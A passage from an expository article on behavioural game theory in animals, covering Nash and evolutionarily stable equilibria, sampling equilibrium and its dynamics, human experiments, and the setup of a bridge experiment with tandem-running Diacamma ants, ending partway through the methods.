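# Behavioural game theory in animals: bounded rationality, coordination and conflict in ants and other species

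## Games, equilibria and three ways of explaining an animal's choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Mathematicians and economists developed it in the mid-twentieth century with human players in mind, and biologists adopted it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Behavioural game theory, a later branch, compares the theory's predictions with what players do, and has mostly studied people. A few researchers now study other animals in the same way, including ants. Their work draws on both the economic and biological traditions, which use the same words for rather different things.

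A game consists of two or more players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is only a number. It may stand for offspring, food, time saved or plain preference, and an argument that works for one of these can fail for another. When two players have a few strategies each, a payoff matrix lists all the outcomes. Suppose two ants grip the same piece of food and each can pull left or right. If both pull left they reach a nearby nest entrance, if both pull right they reach a more distant one, and if they pull against each other the food stays where it is. With payoffs that stand for time saved, the matrix might look like this (the first number in each cell goes to the ant whose choices label the rows):

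| | Other pulls left | Other pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull left** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Pull right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe a test for one: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. The ants are in equilibrium when both pull left. They are also in equilibrium when both pull right, because an ant that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, although each would do better if both pulled left. A game with two or more equilibria in which the players do best by matching their choices is a coordination game. The definition of equilibrium does not specify which of the two equilibria the ants should choose.

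Both of these equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone loses by it. If the payoff for pulling in opposite directions rises from 0 to 1, both pulling right is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer strict, because a player who deviates alone neither gains nor loses. The distinction between strict and non-strict equilibria matters a good deal in biology.

Left and right are pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure one, as if the player tossed a weighted coin. In the original matrix, if the other ant pulls left with probability q, pulling left earns 2q on average and pulling right earns 1 − q. The two are equal when q = 1/3, so there is a third equilibrium in which each ant pulls left one time in three and earns 2/3 on average. Each ant's probability is the one that makes the *other* ant indifferent between left and right. Since every strategy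 earns 2/3 against an opponent who mixes this way, neither ant has a positive reason to keep to her own mixture. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed.

### Hawks, Doves and evolutionary stability

Biologists came to these ideas while trying to explain why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but do not attack when an opponent exposes its flank. The usual explanation in the 1960s was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether selection acting on individuals could produce the same restraint.

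The simplest model of the problem has only two strategies, and Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, gave its solution. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury that costs C. A Dove displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. Two Hawks have equal chances of victory and injury, so each expects (V − C)/2, while two Doves settle the matter peacefully and expect V/2 each. Payoffs here stand for fitness, the change in an animal's expected number of offspring. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal whose strategies label the rows are:

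| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

A rare Hawk in a population of Doves earns 2 while the others earn 1, so Hawks spread. Doves also spread when they are rare, because a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the others earn −1. If a fraction p of opponents play Hawk, a Hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) on average and a Dove earns 1 − p. The population is at equilibrium when these are equal, at p = 1/2. For any V smaller than C, the same calculation gives p = V/C. At p = 1/2 every animal earns 1/2 on average, half of what it would earn in an all-Dove population. Selection on individuals therefore limits fighting here but does not produce the best outcome for the group.

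Is the balance stable? The concept that Maynard Smith and Price introduced to answer this is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once common in a population, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that the mutant does worse against the common type; or
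- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the mutant does equally well against the common type but worse than the common type when the opponent is another mutant.

In Hawk-Dove, the half-and-half mixed strategy fails the first condition, because every mutant earns 1/2 against it, but it meets the second. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, it earns 2(1/2 − q)² more than the mutant earns against itself, which is positive unless q is 1/2. In the altered coordination game, always pulling right fails both conditions. A rare left-puller in a population of right-pullers earns 1 like everyone else, but two left-pullers that meet earn 2 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses a game with these payoffs to show why a Nash equilibrium is not enough to predict how a population will evolve, because mutants can become established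 by chance and then take over. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not ESSs, and some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS.

Maynard Smith and Price themselves tested a richer set of five strategies, simulating 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Against Hawks, Hawk averaged −19.5, while "Mouse", which flees from any dangerous attack, averaged +19.5. "Retaliator", which fights conventionally unless attacked and then hits back, did best overall. They call Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it, but it does not quite meet their own formal definition. Mouse and Retaliator both score 29.0 against Retaliators and against Mice, so Mice can increase by drift. If Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, a more provocative strategy replaces Retaliator.

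A mixed ESS can also describe two different populations. Each animal may play Hawk at random in half of its encounters, or half the animals may be born Hawks and half Doves. Maynard Smith and Parker allow both readings, and only records of the same individuals over several contests can show which one applies.

Hawk-Dove has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one contestant escalates and the other gives way, but a population can use them only if something, such as ownership, settles which animal does which. If every animal plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, and holds each role half the time, it gets an average payoff of 1, whereas a mutant that ignores roles and plays Hawk or Dove with equal probability gets only 1/2. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the reverse convention, in which owners give way, is also stable, even when the role makes no difference to the value of the prize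 or the chance of winning a fight. Animals that can tell their roles apart can therefore settle a conflict by a very simple rule, without any calculation.

### Who does the choosing?

In the models described so far, no individual makes a decision. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) wrote that game theorists assume people use reason to choose strategies that satisfy their desires, whereas natural selection selects animals' strategies according to fitness. He saw this as an advantage. Money and injury are hard to place on one scale of human preference, but food and wounds both affect reproduction, so they can be measured in the common unit of fitness.

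On this first explanation, the animal needs no knowledge of the game. It inherits a rule and must be able to detect the cues the rule mentions, such as who arrived first. The contestants in the 1973 simulation had no memory of earlier contests. The explanation does require enough generations of selection on heritable differences in behaviour, and a genetic system that lets selection work. The second requirement can fail. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein, in a contribution to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, recall that population geneticists had found plausible cases in which average fitness falls under selection, because recombination breaks up successful combinations of genes. They replied with a theorem showing that, in a standard model with two genes, a population may rest for a while at other states, but only a Nash equilibrium can hold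 out against every new mutant. They compare the process to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before the terminus.

The second explanation is that an animal learns during its own lifetime, by trying different actions and repeating those that worked. The chapter *Learning the ESS*, in Maynard Smith's 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, takes an example from Richard Dawkins. Baldwin and Meese kept pairs of pigs in a box where a lever at one end released food at the other. When a pair settled into a stable pattern, the dominant pig pressed the lever and then ran the length of the box, while the subordinate waited by the food. The dominant pig is rewarded for pressing as long as some food remains when it arrives, and the subordinate is rewarded for waiting. Neither pig has to understand the other's position. Each needs to distinguish its own actions, notice what follows from them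 and remember it for long enough to act on it. The payoff also has to be something the animal can experience, such as food or lost time, because the number of its surviving offspring becomes clear far too late for it to learn from.

Nash had already described something like this for human players, in a passage of his doctoral thesis that went unpublished and was little known for decades. The economist Jörgen Weibull discusses it in the same seminar. Nash imagined large populations whose members play a game repeatedly without knowing its structure. They merely "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of the available strategies. If they learn the true average payoff of each strategy, they will use only the best ones, and the population will reach a Nash equilibrium without anyone reasoning about the other players. At least some simple learners also reach equilibrium in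 simulations. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* reports that artificial agents that learned from their own returns settled on one of the pure Nash equilibria in games where no option was best whatever the other player did.

An animal that has tried each option only once or twice does not know the true average payoffs. If it keeps whichever action happened to turn out best, the population may settle at what economists call a sampling equilibrium rather than at the Nash equilibrium. Where a learner ends up therefore depends on how much it samples and how it uses the results.

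The third explanation comes from classical game theory: the player decides what to do by reasoning about the opponent. Nash also describes this in his thesis, for a game played just once, and calls it "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The player must know both sides' available strategies and payoffs. She also needs a reason to expect a particular choice from the opponent, usually the belief that the opponent is reasoning in the same way. Exactly how much knowledge is enough for an equilibrium is a technical question, but these requirements are clearly demanding for an animal such as a pig.

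These explanations can overlap. The capacity to learn is itself a product of selection, so selection may have produced the rule an animal learns by, while experience determines what it learns. The explanations can also share the same mathematics, which makes them harder to tell apart. In the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for selection among inherited strategies, a strategy grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same equation follows if individuals compare themselves with a random neighbour and copy the better performer with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Finding Hawks at the predicted frequency is therefore very little evidence of how the population reached it.

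To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the animals' situation and observe how they respond. An animal that follows a fixed inherited rule should play much the same way in its first encounter as in its fiftieth. An animal that learns should make mistakes early on and change its behaviour when its own results change. An animal that reasons should respond to information about its opponent's payoffs before the opponent behaves any differently. Neither of the others would do this unless the inherited rule happened to include the relevant cue. Few animal studies include all of these controls.

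### Bounded rationality and behavioural game theory

Doubts about the third explanation began with humans. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1953), who made the limits of human reasoning a subject for economics, set out to describe choice by organisms with limited powers of computation. A later version of the paper refers to the abilities "actually possessed by organisms, including man", so other species were within its scope from the start. Choice under limits on knowledge, memory and computation became known as bounded rationality. The term covers a wide range of behaviour, from a person reasoning two steps ahead and then stopping to an animal repeating whatever worked last time.

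Behavioural game theory applies this outlook to games, studying how people depart from Nash predictions and trying to make more accurate ones. Experiments began soon after the equilibrium was proposed. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, ran the game later known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, but players in that experiment and many later ones have often cooperated to some degree. Holt and Roth report that people converge quickly on the equilibrium in some games, but that it remains a poor predictor of behaviour in others.

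The repairs to Nash equilibrium that Holt and Roth describe make different assumptions about the player. Learning models let behaviour start away from equilibrium and change with experience. "Quantal response" models keep the payoffs but add noise, so that players choose the better option less reliably when the difference in payoff is small. In some games the effects of this noise build on each other and push behaviour to the opposite side of the possible range from the Nash prediction. Other models add a concern for fairness to the player's preferences, or assume that the player reasons imperfectly about what the opponent is thinking. Learning and noise seem easy enough to apply to an insect, but imperfect reasoning about an opponent's thoughts does not, at least without evidence that the insect reasons about them at all.

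In *A game played by tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note that behavioural game theory has mostly been applied to humans, chimpanzees and monkeys. They explicitly distinguish their analysis of ants meeting on a narrow path from evolutionary game theory, and treat the ants' decisions as shaped by experience. Whether that treatment is justified depends partly on how the ants behave and partly on what the rival explanations would have predicted for the same encounters. The same is true for animals that get stuck in groups, compete for food or decide when to abandon a fight. In each case, the question is whether a simple player that learns from a little experience explains the animals' behaviour better than an inherited strategy or a player that reasons.

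## Choosing by trying each action once: sampling equilibrium

The best-developed model of a player who learns from very little experience comes from economics. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) illustrates it with a newcomer to a town who needs a route to work. She knows that other people use the roads but not which ones are congested, so she drives each route once and from then on takes whichever was quickest. If she tried the best road on the day of a baseball game, she may never use it again. Her own driving then adds to the traffic that the next newcomer samples.

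Osborne and Rubinstein call such players procedurally rational. The newcomer has clear preferences and picks the action that gave her the best result, but she forms no belief about the other drivers. She links each action directly to an outcome, and she need not realise that anyone else's behaviour contributed to it. All she has to know about the game is which actions are open to her.

### The procedure and its equilibrium

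Take a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game, one in which both players have the same actions and the same payoffs. A newcomer tries every action once, each time against a fresh opponent. She adopts the action that earned the most, choosing at random if there is a tie. Let α(a) be the share of the population that plays action a, and w(a, α) the probability that a comes out best in a newcomer's trials. The population is at an S(1) equilibrium, the "1" being the number of trials per action, when

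w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a.

Newcomers then choose each action exactly as often as the population already plays it, so their arrival changes nothing.

Osborne and Rubinstein's first example has two actions. The payoffs to the player whose actions label the rows are:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | 4 |
| **b** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a share p of the population plays a. With probability 1 − p, the newcomer's trial of a meets an opponent playing b and earns 4, which is more than b can ever earn. With probability p it earns only 2, and then a wins only if her trial of b earned 1, which also has probability 1 − p. So a wins with probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². In the sampling equilibrium this equals p, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. The mixed Nash equilibrium instead equates the average payoffs, 4 − 2p for a and 1 + 2p for b, which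 gives p = 0.75.

The two answers differ because a Nash player compares a and b against the same mixture of opponents, while a sampler compares one result of a with one result of b, and the opponents in those two meetings may have behaved differently. With a single trial of each action, only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size. If the 4 in the table becomes 100, the Nash share of a rises to 0.99 and the S(1) share stays at 0.62. Other changes affect a sampler but not a Nash player. If both payoffs in the left-hand column rise by 3, both actions gain equally when the opponent plays a, so the Nash equilibrium is still 0.75. But b now earns 6 against an a-player, more than a ever earns, so a does better only when the trial of b meets a b-player, and the S(1) share of a drops to 0.5. Experimenters can therefore tell the two kinds of player apart by changing the payoffs.

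The difference is easy to see in Hawk-Dove. When the harm from injury, C, exceeds the value of the resource, V, a Hawk gets the highest payoff, V, if it meets a Dove and the lowest, (V − C)/2, if it meets another Hawk. A Dove gets V/2 against a Dove and 0 against a Hawk. A sampler therefore adopts Hawk exactly when her trial of Hawk meets a Dove, so the equilibrium share of Hawks is one half, however much C exceeds V. With V = 2 and C = 4, the evolutionarily stable mixture is also half Hawks. If C rises to 20, the stable mixture contains only 10 per cent Hawks, but samplers still play Hawk half the time.

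Osborne and Rubinstein offer two readings of the equilibrium. In the first, players experiment when they enter the population, as the driver does. In the second, which they call virtual experimentation, a player arrives at a result for each action in her head, drawing on similar games, what she has seen happen to others or what she learned at school. This mental process may be random, but it has to produce each result as often as the opponents' actual behaviour would. Literal experimentation seems the more natural reading for most animals, and it is easier to test because it implies a period of trying things out followed by a settled choice.

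Every symmetric game with finitely many actions has at least one S(1) equilibrium. This is because w changes continuously with α and, by Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from the set of possible mixtures to itself leaves some mixture unchanged. A population in which everyone plays the same action is at an S(1) equilibrium if and only if that action forms a strict Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium is not strict, some newcomers will find another action just as good and adopt it. In the altered pulling game, where ants that pull against each other earn 1 instead of 0, a newcomer among right-pullers earns 1 whichever way she pulls, so half of such newcomers would choose left.

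### Actions that should never be used

An action is strictly dominated if another action earns more whatever the opponent does. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated action. In equilibrium, samplers also never use one in a two-player game with only two actions, but they can when there are three.

Osborne and Rubinstein's example is a pair of people who each own two books. Each values her own books at 1 apiece and her partner's at 3 apiece, and each decides how many to give away, with no promise of anything in return:

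| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Give 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Give 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving nothing always yields 1 more than giving one book. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore one in which everyone gives nothing, and this is also an S(1) equilibrium. In another S(1) equilibrium, 52 per cent of people give nothing, 28 per cent give one book and 20 per cent give both. A newcomer who gives one book to a generous partner and nothing to a stingy one gets 7 the first time and 2 the second. She concludes that giving is better, although the difference is due to her first partner's generosity. Such mistakes raise the population's average payoff from 2 to about 3.4. Their effect is limited because a dominated action is never more common in equilibrium than the action that dominates it.

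### The sampling dynamic

Which of the two book-exchange equilibria should we expect? Osborne and Rubinstein's theory is static and gives no answer. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, supplied one by writing down how the population changes. Suppose that individuals leave at a steady rate, and that newcomers who choose by sampling replace them. In suitable units of time, the share of each action then changes at the rate

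dα(a)/dt = w(a, α) − α(a).

An action becomes more common when the share of newcomers who find it best in their trials exceeds the share of the population currently playing it. The resting points of this sampling dynamic are exactly the S(1) equilibria, but the population may not return to some of them after a small disturbance.

In a population where a small fraction ε give one book and everyone else gives none, almost every newcomer meets only non-givers and learns to give nothing. But she has a probability ε of meeting a giver when she tries giving one book, which earns her 4, and the same probability when she tries giving two, which earns her 3. Both payoffs beat the 2 she gets by giving nothing to a non-giver. So about 2ε of the newcomers become givers, while givers make up only ε of the population, and giving spreads. The strict Nash equilibrium, in which everyone plays the dominant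 strategy of giving nothing, is therefore unstable. In Sethi's simulation, a population that began with 98 per cent non-givers moved quickly and steadily to the mixed equilibrium.

This cannot happen under the replicator dynamics, or under any other process in which more successful actions always grow faster than less successful ones, because a strict Nash equilibrium is always stable under such processes. Selection on inherited strategies and sampling by individuals can therefore lead to opposite predictions in the same game, even if the population starts from the same point.

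Sethi gives general conditions for this instability. In a two-player game, a strict equilibrium is unstable if, against each rare deviation the opponent might play, at least two alternative actions earn more than the equilibrium payoff. With three or more players, one such action is enough, because a newcomer who faces several opponents is more likely to meet a deviator. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the only alternative to defection, so the condition cannot be met, and universal defection is stable from every starting point. In Sethi's three-player version, defection is still dominant, but universal defection is unstable and the population settles with about 28 per cent cooperating.

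The dynamic can also determine which equilibrium a population reaches in a coordination game. In the earlier example, two ants earn 2 each if both pull left, 1 each if both pull right and nothing if they pull in different directions. Suppose a share x of the population pulls left. A newcomer's trial of left meets a left-puller with probability x, and left then earns more than right could. If her trial of left meets a right-puller, she earns 0, which ties with her trial of right only if that trial met a left-puller. Ties are split evenly, so they add x(1 − x)/2 to the probability that she chooses left. The total is x + x(1 − x)/2, which is more than x whenever the population is mixed. The samplers therefore all end up pulling left unless the whole population starts out pulling right. Under the replicator dynamics, they would do so only if more than a third of the population pulled left at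 the start.

### More than one sample

Few learners would settle permanently on an action after a single trial, so in an S(k) equilibrium players try each action k times and adopt the one with the highest total payoff. Because payoffs are added, their sizes matter as well as their ranking. In the two-action example above, the share of a rises from 0.62 with one sample to 0.64 with two and 0.69 with ten, approaching the Nash value of 0.75. Osborne and Rubinstein proved that whenever S(k) equilibria converge as k grows, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. If the game has only one symmetric Nash equilibrium, they converge to that one.

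Players can earn less when they have more information. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, the top action earns 0 against itself and 2 against the bottom action, while the bottom action earns 0 against the top and 1 against itself. Players who sample each action once choose the top action 59 per cent of the time and earn about 0.66 on average. As the number of samples per action, k, increases, the share choosing the top action approaches 100 per cent and the average payoff falls towards zero.

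The ants also escape the worse equilibrium only if they sample very little. Suppose nearly all of them pull right and a newcomer tries each direction three times. If she meets one left-puller while trying left, left earns her a total of 2, but three ordinary meetings while trying right earn her 3. She would need to meet two left-pullers to prefer left, and that happens too rarely to start a shift to left, so pulling right becomes stable.

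Going from one sample of each action to two can move behaviour away from Nash equilibrium, as Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) show in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. In "best experienced payoff dynamics", individuals test actions and keep the one that gave the highest payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. With one sample, everybody ends up defecting. Now suppose newcomers try each action k times, where k is at least 2, and a small share ε of the population cooperates. A newcomer has a chance of roughly kε of meeting a cooperator while trying cooperation, in which case she gets 1 once and −l the other k − 1 times. If l is less than 1/(k − 1), her total is positive and cooperation looks better than defection.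 About kε of the newcomers then become cooperators, compared with ε of the population, so defection is unstable.

If g is also below 1/(k − 1), the population settles at a level of cooperation between 28 and 50 per cent from any starting mixture that contains both actions. The level is 28.2 per cent for two samples, 33.2 for three and 41.0 for ten, but the range of payoffs that produces this result narrows as the number of samples rises. In any given game, universal defection is stable if players take enough samples. When l = 0.4, for example, it is stable with one sample, unstable with two or three, and stable again with four or more. A one-sample model may therefore poorly predict the behaviour of an animal that samples twice.

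William Sandholm, Segismundo Izquierdo and Luis Izquierdo (2020) gave general criteria for stability when players may test only some of their actions. Arigapudi and colleagues sharpened these criteria for players who test all their actions, and showed that every strict symmetric equilibrium has a threshold, which depends on the game. Among sample sizes of two or more, the equilibrium is stable at or above the threshold and unstable below it. In the Centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and each would like to stop just before the other does. Reasoning backwards from the last move leads a rational player to stop at once, but Sandholm and the Izquierdos found in earlier work that samplers keep the game going even when k is large. Osborne and Rubinstein had obtained a similar result for one sample and were uneasy about it because it makes sense only if the players fail to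 grasp the structure of the game, an objection that carries less weight for animals.

### Tests with people

The largest direct test of sampling equilibrium is Selten and Chmura's *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (2008). In it, 864 students at the University of Bonn each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds, with opponents changing at random within groups of eight. Each game had two actions per player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players mix. In the most lopsided of the first six games, Nash equilibrium predicts that one player goes left 91 per cent of the time. Sampling equilibrium with six trials of each action predicts 64.5 per cent, and the students went left 69 per cent of the time. Nash equilibrium predicts that the other player goes up 9.1 per cent of the time and sampling equilibrium predicts 7.1 per cent, while the students went up 7.9 per cent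 of the time.

Selten and Chmura compared five theories across all the games by the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. Nash equilibrium came last. Sampling equilibrium came second, behind Selten's impulse balance theory, in which players move towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round and count losses double. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in their comment *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found errors in the calculations. After correction, Nash still fits clearly worst, but the other four theories fit about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in their reply *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections. They maintained that sampling equilibrium does somewhat better than quantal response equilibrium, the theory of noisy choice, but conceded that the tests only weakly separate the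 four alternatives to Nash.

One of those alternatives, "action sampling", closely resembles payoff sampling. The player remembers a few of her opponents' recent moves and chooses the best reply to them. She has to know her own payoff matrix and observe what her opponents did, whereas a payoff sampler needs only her own results. The students had all of this information, and the overall frequencies do not show which kind of sampling they used, if either. The difference is fundamental for an animal, because only action sampling requires some understanding of the game.

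The experiment does allow a sharper test, because Selten and Chmura arranged the twelve games in pairs, adding a constant to one player's payoffs in one column and to the other player's in one row. As in the earlier worked example, this doesn't change the predictions of Nash equilibrium, quantal response or action sampling, but it does change that of payoff sampling. For the lopsided game, payoff sampling predicts that the frequency of left will rise from 64.5 to 69.1 per cent, but among the students it fell from 69.0 to 56.4 per cent. Other pairs fit better, and random variation between groups was considerable, but the largest observed shift was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

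The number of samples is also a problem, because six was chosen by fitting the data, and one sample did not fit as well. According to Selten and colleagues, the sample sizes that Brunner and colleagues estimated for payoff sampling ranged from one to six across sets of experiments. If researchers can choose k after seeing the results, the theory is much easier to fit than it first appears. Evidence for sampling equilibrium in people therefore does not necessarily support S(1).

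Evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is also suggestive. Arigapudi and colleagues cite a survey by Mengel (2018) of 29 experimental sessions in which people played the game with strangers and cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average. They argue that two or three samples are realistic in a short experiment, and for those numbers their model predicts 24 to 33 per cent cooperation when l is small enough. Cooperation in the experiments also fell as l rose and did not depend on g, which fits the sampling model better than noisy choice or a taste for fairness. But the fit is looser than the averages make it look, because the median l in these games was 1, and two-sample players should stop cooperating altogether when l is above 1. The participants could also see the payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues point out that a better test would show players only their own results, which is the usual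 situation for an animal.

In games with more players, the model's predictions are harder to explain in other ways. Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi (2015) extended the model to common-pool games, in which each person divides tokens between a private return and a shared resource that Nash players overexploit. Sethi (2019), in *Rationality and Complexity in Games*, works out a simple case of a related problem, contributing to a public good, in which three players have one token each. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and a token contributed is worth μ to everybody. When μ is between 1/2 and 1, each player does better by keeping her token, but one-sample players contribute 28 per cent of the time. Altruism could also produce such contributions. When μ is greater than 1, selfish and altruistic players alike should always contribute, but one-sample players do so only 72 per cent of the time.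 A newcomer who contributes alongside a free-rider and keeps her token alongside two contributors will draw the wrong lesson, just as the book-givers do. Withholding when μ is greater than 1 would be good evidence that generosity is not the whole explanation, though noisy choice might also produce some of it.

### Could evolution favour one sample?

If sampling once leads to so many mistakes, we might expect selection to replace it with something better. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, argue that the reverse can happen. In a stag hunt, two people can cooperate to catch a stag or defect and settle for a hare:

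| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | S |
| **Defect** | T | 0 |

In the ordinary stag hunt 1 > T ≥ 0 > S, so the worst outcome is to go after the stag alone. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty change this to 1 > 0 > S > T, which makes letting down a willing partner the worst outcome. They reason that humans care about their reputations and would rather be cheated than cheat.

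Das Bairagya and Chakraborty then model a population with two types of player. Fully rational players maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs about their partner. One-sample players use their beliefs to imagine one result for each action, then choose the action with the better result. When two players meet, they revise their beliefs repeatedly until these settle, and only then collect their payoffs. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty average the payoffs over all possible starting beliefs, using an approximation that follows average beliefs and ignores random fluctuations around them. Throughout the range of payoffs allowed by their ranking, one-sample play is an ESS against both fully rational and two-sample mutants. Full rationality is an ESS against one-sample players in only part of that range.

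Let x be the probability that a one-sample player's partner cooperates. If her sample of cooperation meets a cooperator, it earns 1, the highest payoff in the game, so she cooperates. If it meets a defector, it earns S, which under the altered ranking still beats T, so she also cooperates if her sample of defection met a cooperator. She defects only if both samples meet defectors. Her probability of cooperating is therefore x + (1 − x)x = 2x − x², which is larger than x whenever x is between 0 and 1. Two such players reach full cooperation from any starting point except complete mutual distrust, and each earns 1. No mutant can do better against them, and a rational mutant does worse because she ends up in mutual defection if her starting beliefs are pessimistic enough.

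Under the ordinary ranking, cooperation still wins when its sample earns 1, but when it earns S it now loses to both T and 0, so the probability that cooperation wins is x. The population therefore moves neither towards cooperation nor away from it, and every mixture is an S(1) equilibrium. Both cases were already in Sethi's paper, as an example of how the sampling dynamic sometimes selects an equilibrium and sometimes does not. They differ only in whether S is above or below T, that is, in whether it is worse to be let down or to let someone down. A player who compared her two actions against the same partner would never need to compare S with T.

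The evolutionary result can also reverse. An ordinary stag hunt with T = 1/2 and S = −1/2 shows this, using the same averaging method with all starting beliefs equally likely. When two one-sample players meet, their beliefs converge to the average of their starting beliefs, m. Each then cooperates with probability m and, because S and T cancel out, earns m². The average of m² over all starting points is 7/24, or about 0.29. A fully rational player cooperates when she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate, and a one-sample partner ends up doing the same as her. By symmetry, such a pair reaches full cooperation from half of the starting points and full defection from the other half, so the rational player earns 0.5 on average. This is more than one-sample players earn against each other, so she can invade a population of them.

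## Two ants meet on a one-lane path: the Diacamma experiment

The sampling model makes its clearest predictions in small games that the same kinds of player play repeatedly. Das Bairagya and colleagues found such a game in *Diacamma indicum*, an Indian ant whose colonies sometimes move to a new nest along paths too narrow for two-way traffic. When two ants travelling in opposite directions block each other, one must give way before either can go on. In their experiment, posted in September 2025, the ant walking alone always gave way. They argue that sampling equilibrium predicts this, whereas Nash equilibrium also allows an outcome that they never saw.

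### Moving a colony one ant at a time

*D. indicum* lives in eastern and southern India and Sri Lanka. *Tight knit under stress*, a study of what happens when a colony loses most of its leaders during a move, puts colony size at 20 to 300 adults. Colonies have no queen, and a single worker, called a gamergate, reproduces. When a nest becomes unfit to live in, ants that know of a better one lead most of the other adults there by tandem running, in which a leader guides one follower at a time.

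Kaur, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Characterization of recruitment through tandem running in an Indian queenless ant*, filmed six colonies moving to a new nest about a metre away across a sand-floored arena. A leader calls a potential follower to a tandem run by jerking at her antennae, legs or body. Leaders typically made four or five calls, to about three ants, and set off after 16 seconds. The follower walks behind, tapping the leader's rear with her antennae. Mukhopadhyay, Halder and colleagues report in *Restricted antennal movement impacts the tandem running dynamics in a ponerine ant* that this contact lasts the whole journey. At the new nest, the leader leaves the follower and walks back alone to fetch another ant, and is then called a returning leader.

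In a typical colony, about 18 per cent of the ants led at least one run and 78 per cent followed one, or roughly four runs per leader. *Temnothorax* is the other ant genus in which biologists have studied tandem running closely. *Functional and mechanistic diversity in ant tandem communication* reports that *Temnothorax* ants use tandem runs to recruit more recruiters, then carry the passive majority. *Diacamma* uses tandem runs mainly to move that majority, so almost every adult has to walk to the new nest behind a leader, and most leaders have to walk back several times against the flow.

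The ants lay no scent trail during a move. Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) note in *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* that each leader chooses her path independently, without any signal from the colony as a whole.

Kaur and colleagues found that returning leaders moved faster than tandem pairs, with a median speed of 6.6 cm per second against 4.2, or 3.7 if the follower was carrying a pupa. Pairs also separated easily. When they did, the leader usually paused and searched, and she often led a different ant afterwards. Followers who lost their leader generally needed two more leaders to reach the new nest, although none went missing permanently. Delays and separations both keep the colony in the open for longer.

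They also observed that returning leaders sometimes met a potential follower on the way back to the old nest. The leader stopped and invited her and, if she accepted, turned around and led her to the new nest. This matters for the later experiment because it shows that returning leaders sometimes turned back even in an open arena, where nothing blocked their way.

### The bridge

Das Bairagya and colleagues collected their colonies on a university campus in West Bengal between November 2024 and February 2025. They gave every ant a unique paint mark and kept only colonies that had a gamergate. To reach the new nest, the ants had to cross a 77 cm bridge with a 14.7 cm stretch that was 0.5 cm wide, about half the length of an adult ant.

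The narrow stretch was near the old nest for six colonies, which averaged 102 adult females, and near the new nest for another six, which averaged 99. Its position determines which nest is closer when two ants meet, and so how much time each would lose by going one way or the other.

The researchers let a colony settle for 15 minutes, then took the roof off its nest and shone a white light on it from 15 cm above. A video camera recorded the narrow stretch at 25 frames per second. After each move they cleaned the bridge with ethanol, in case the colony had left chemical traces that could influence the next move.

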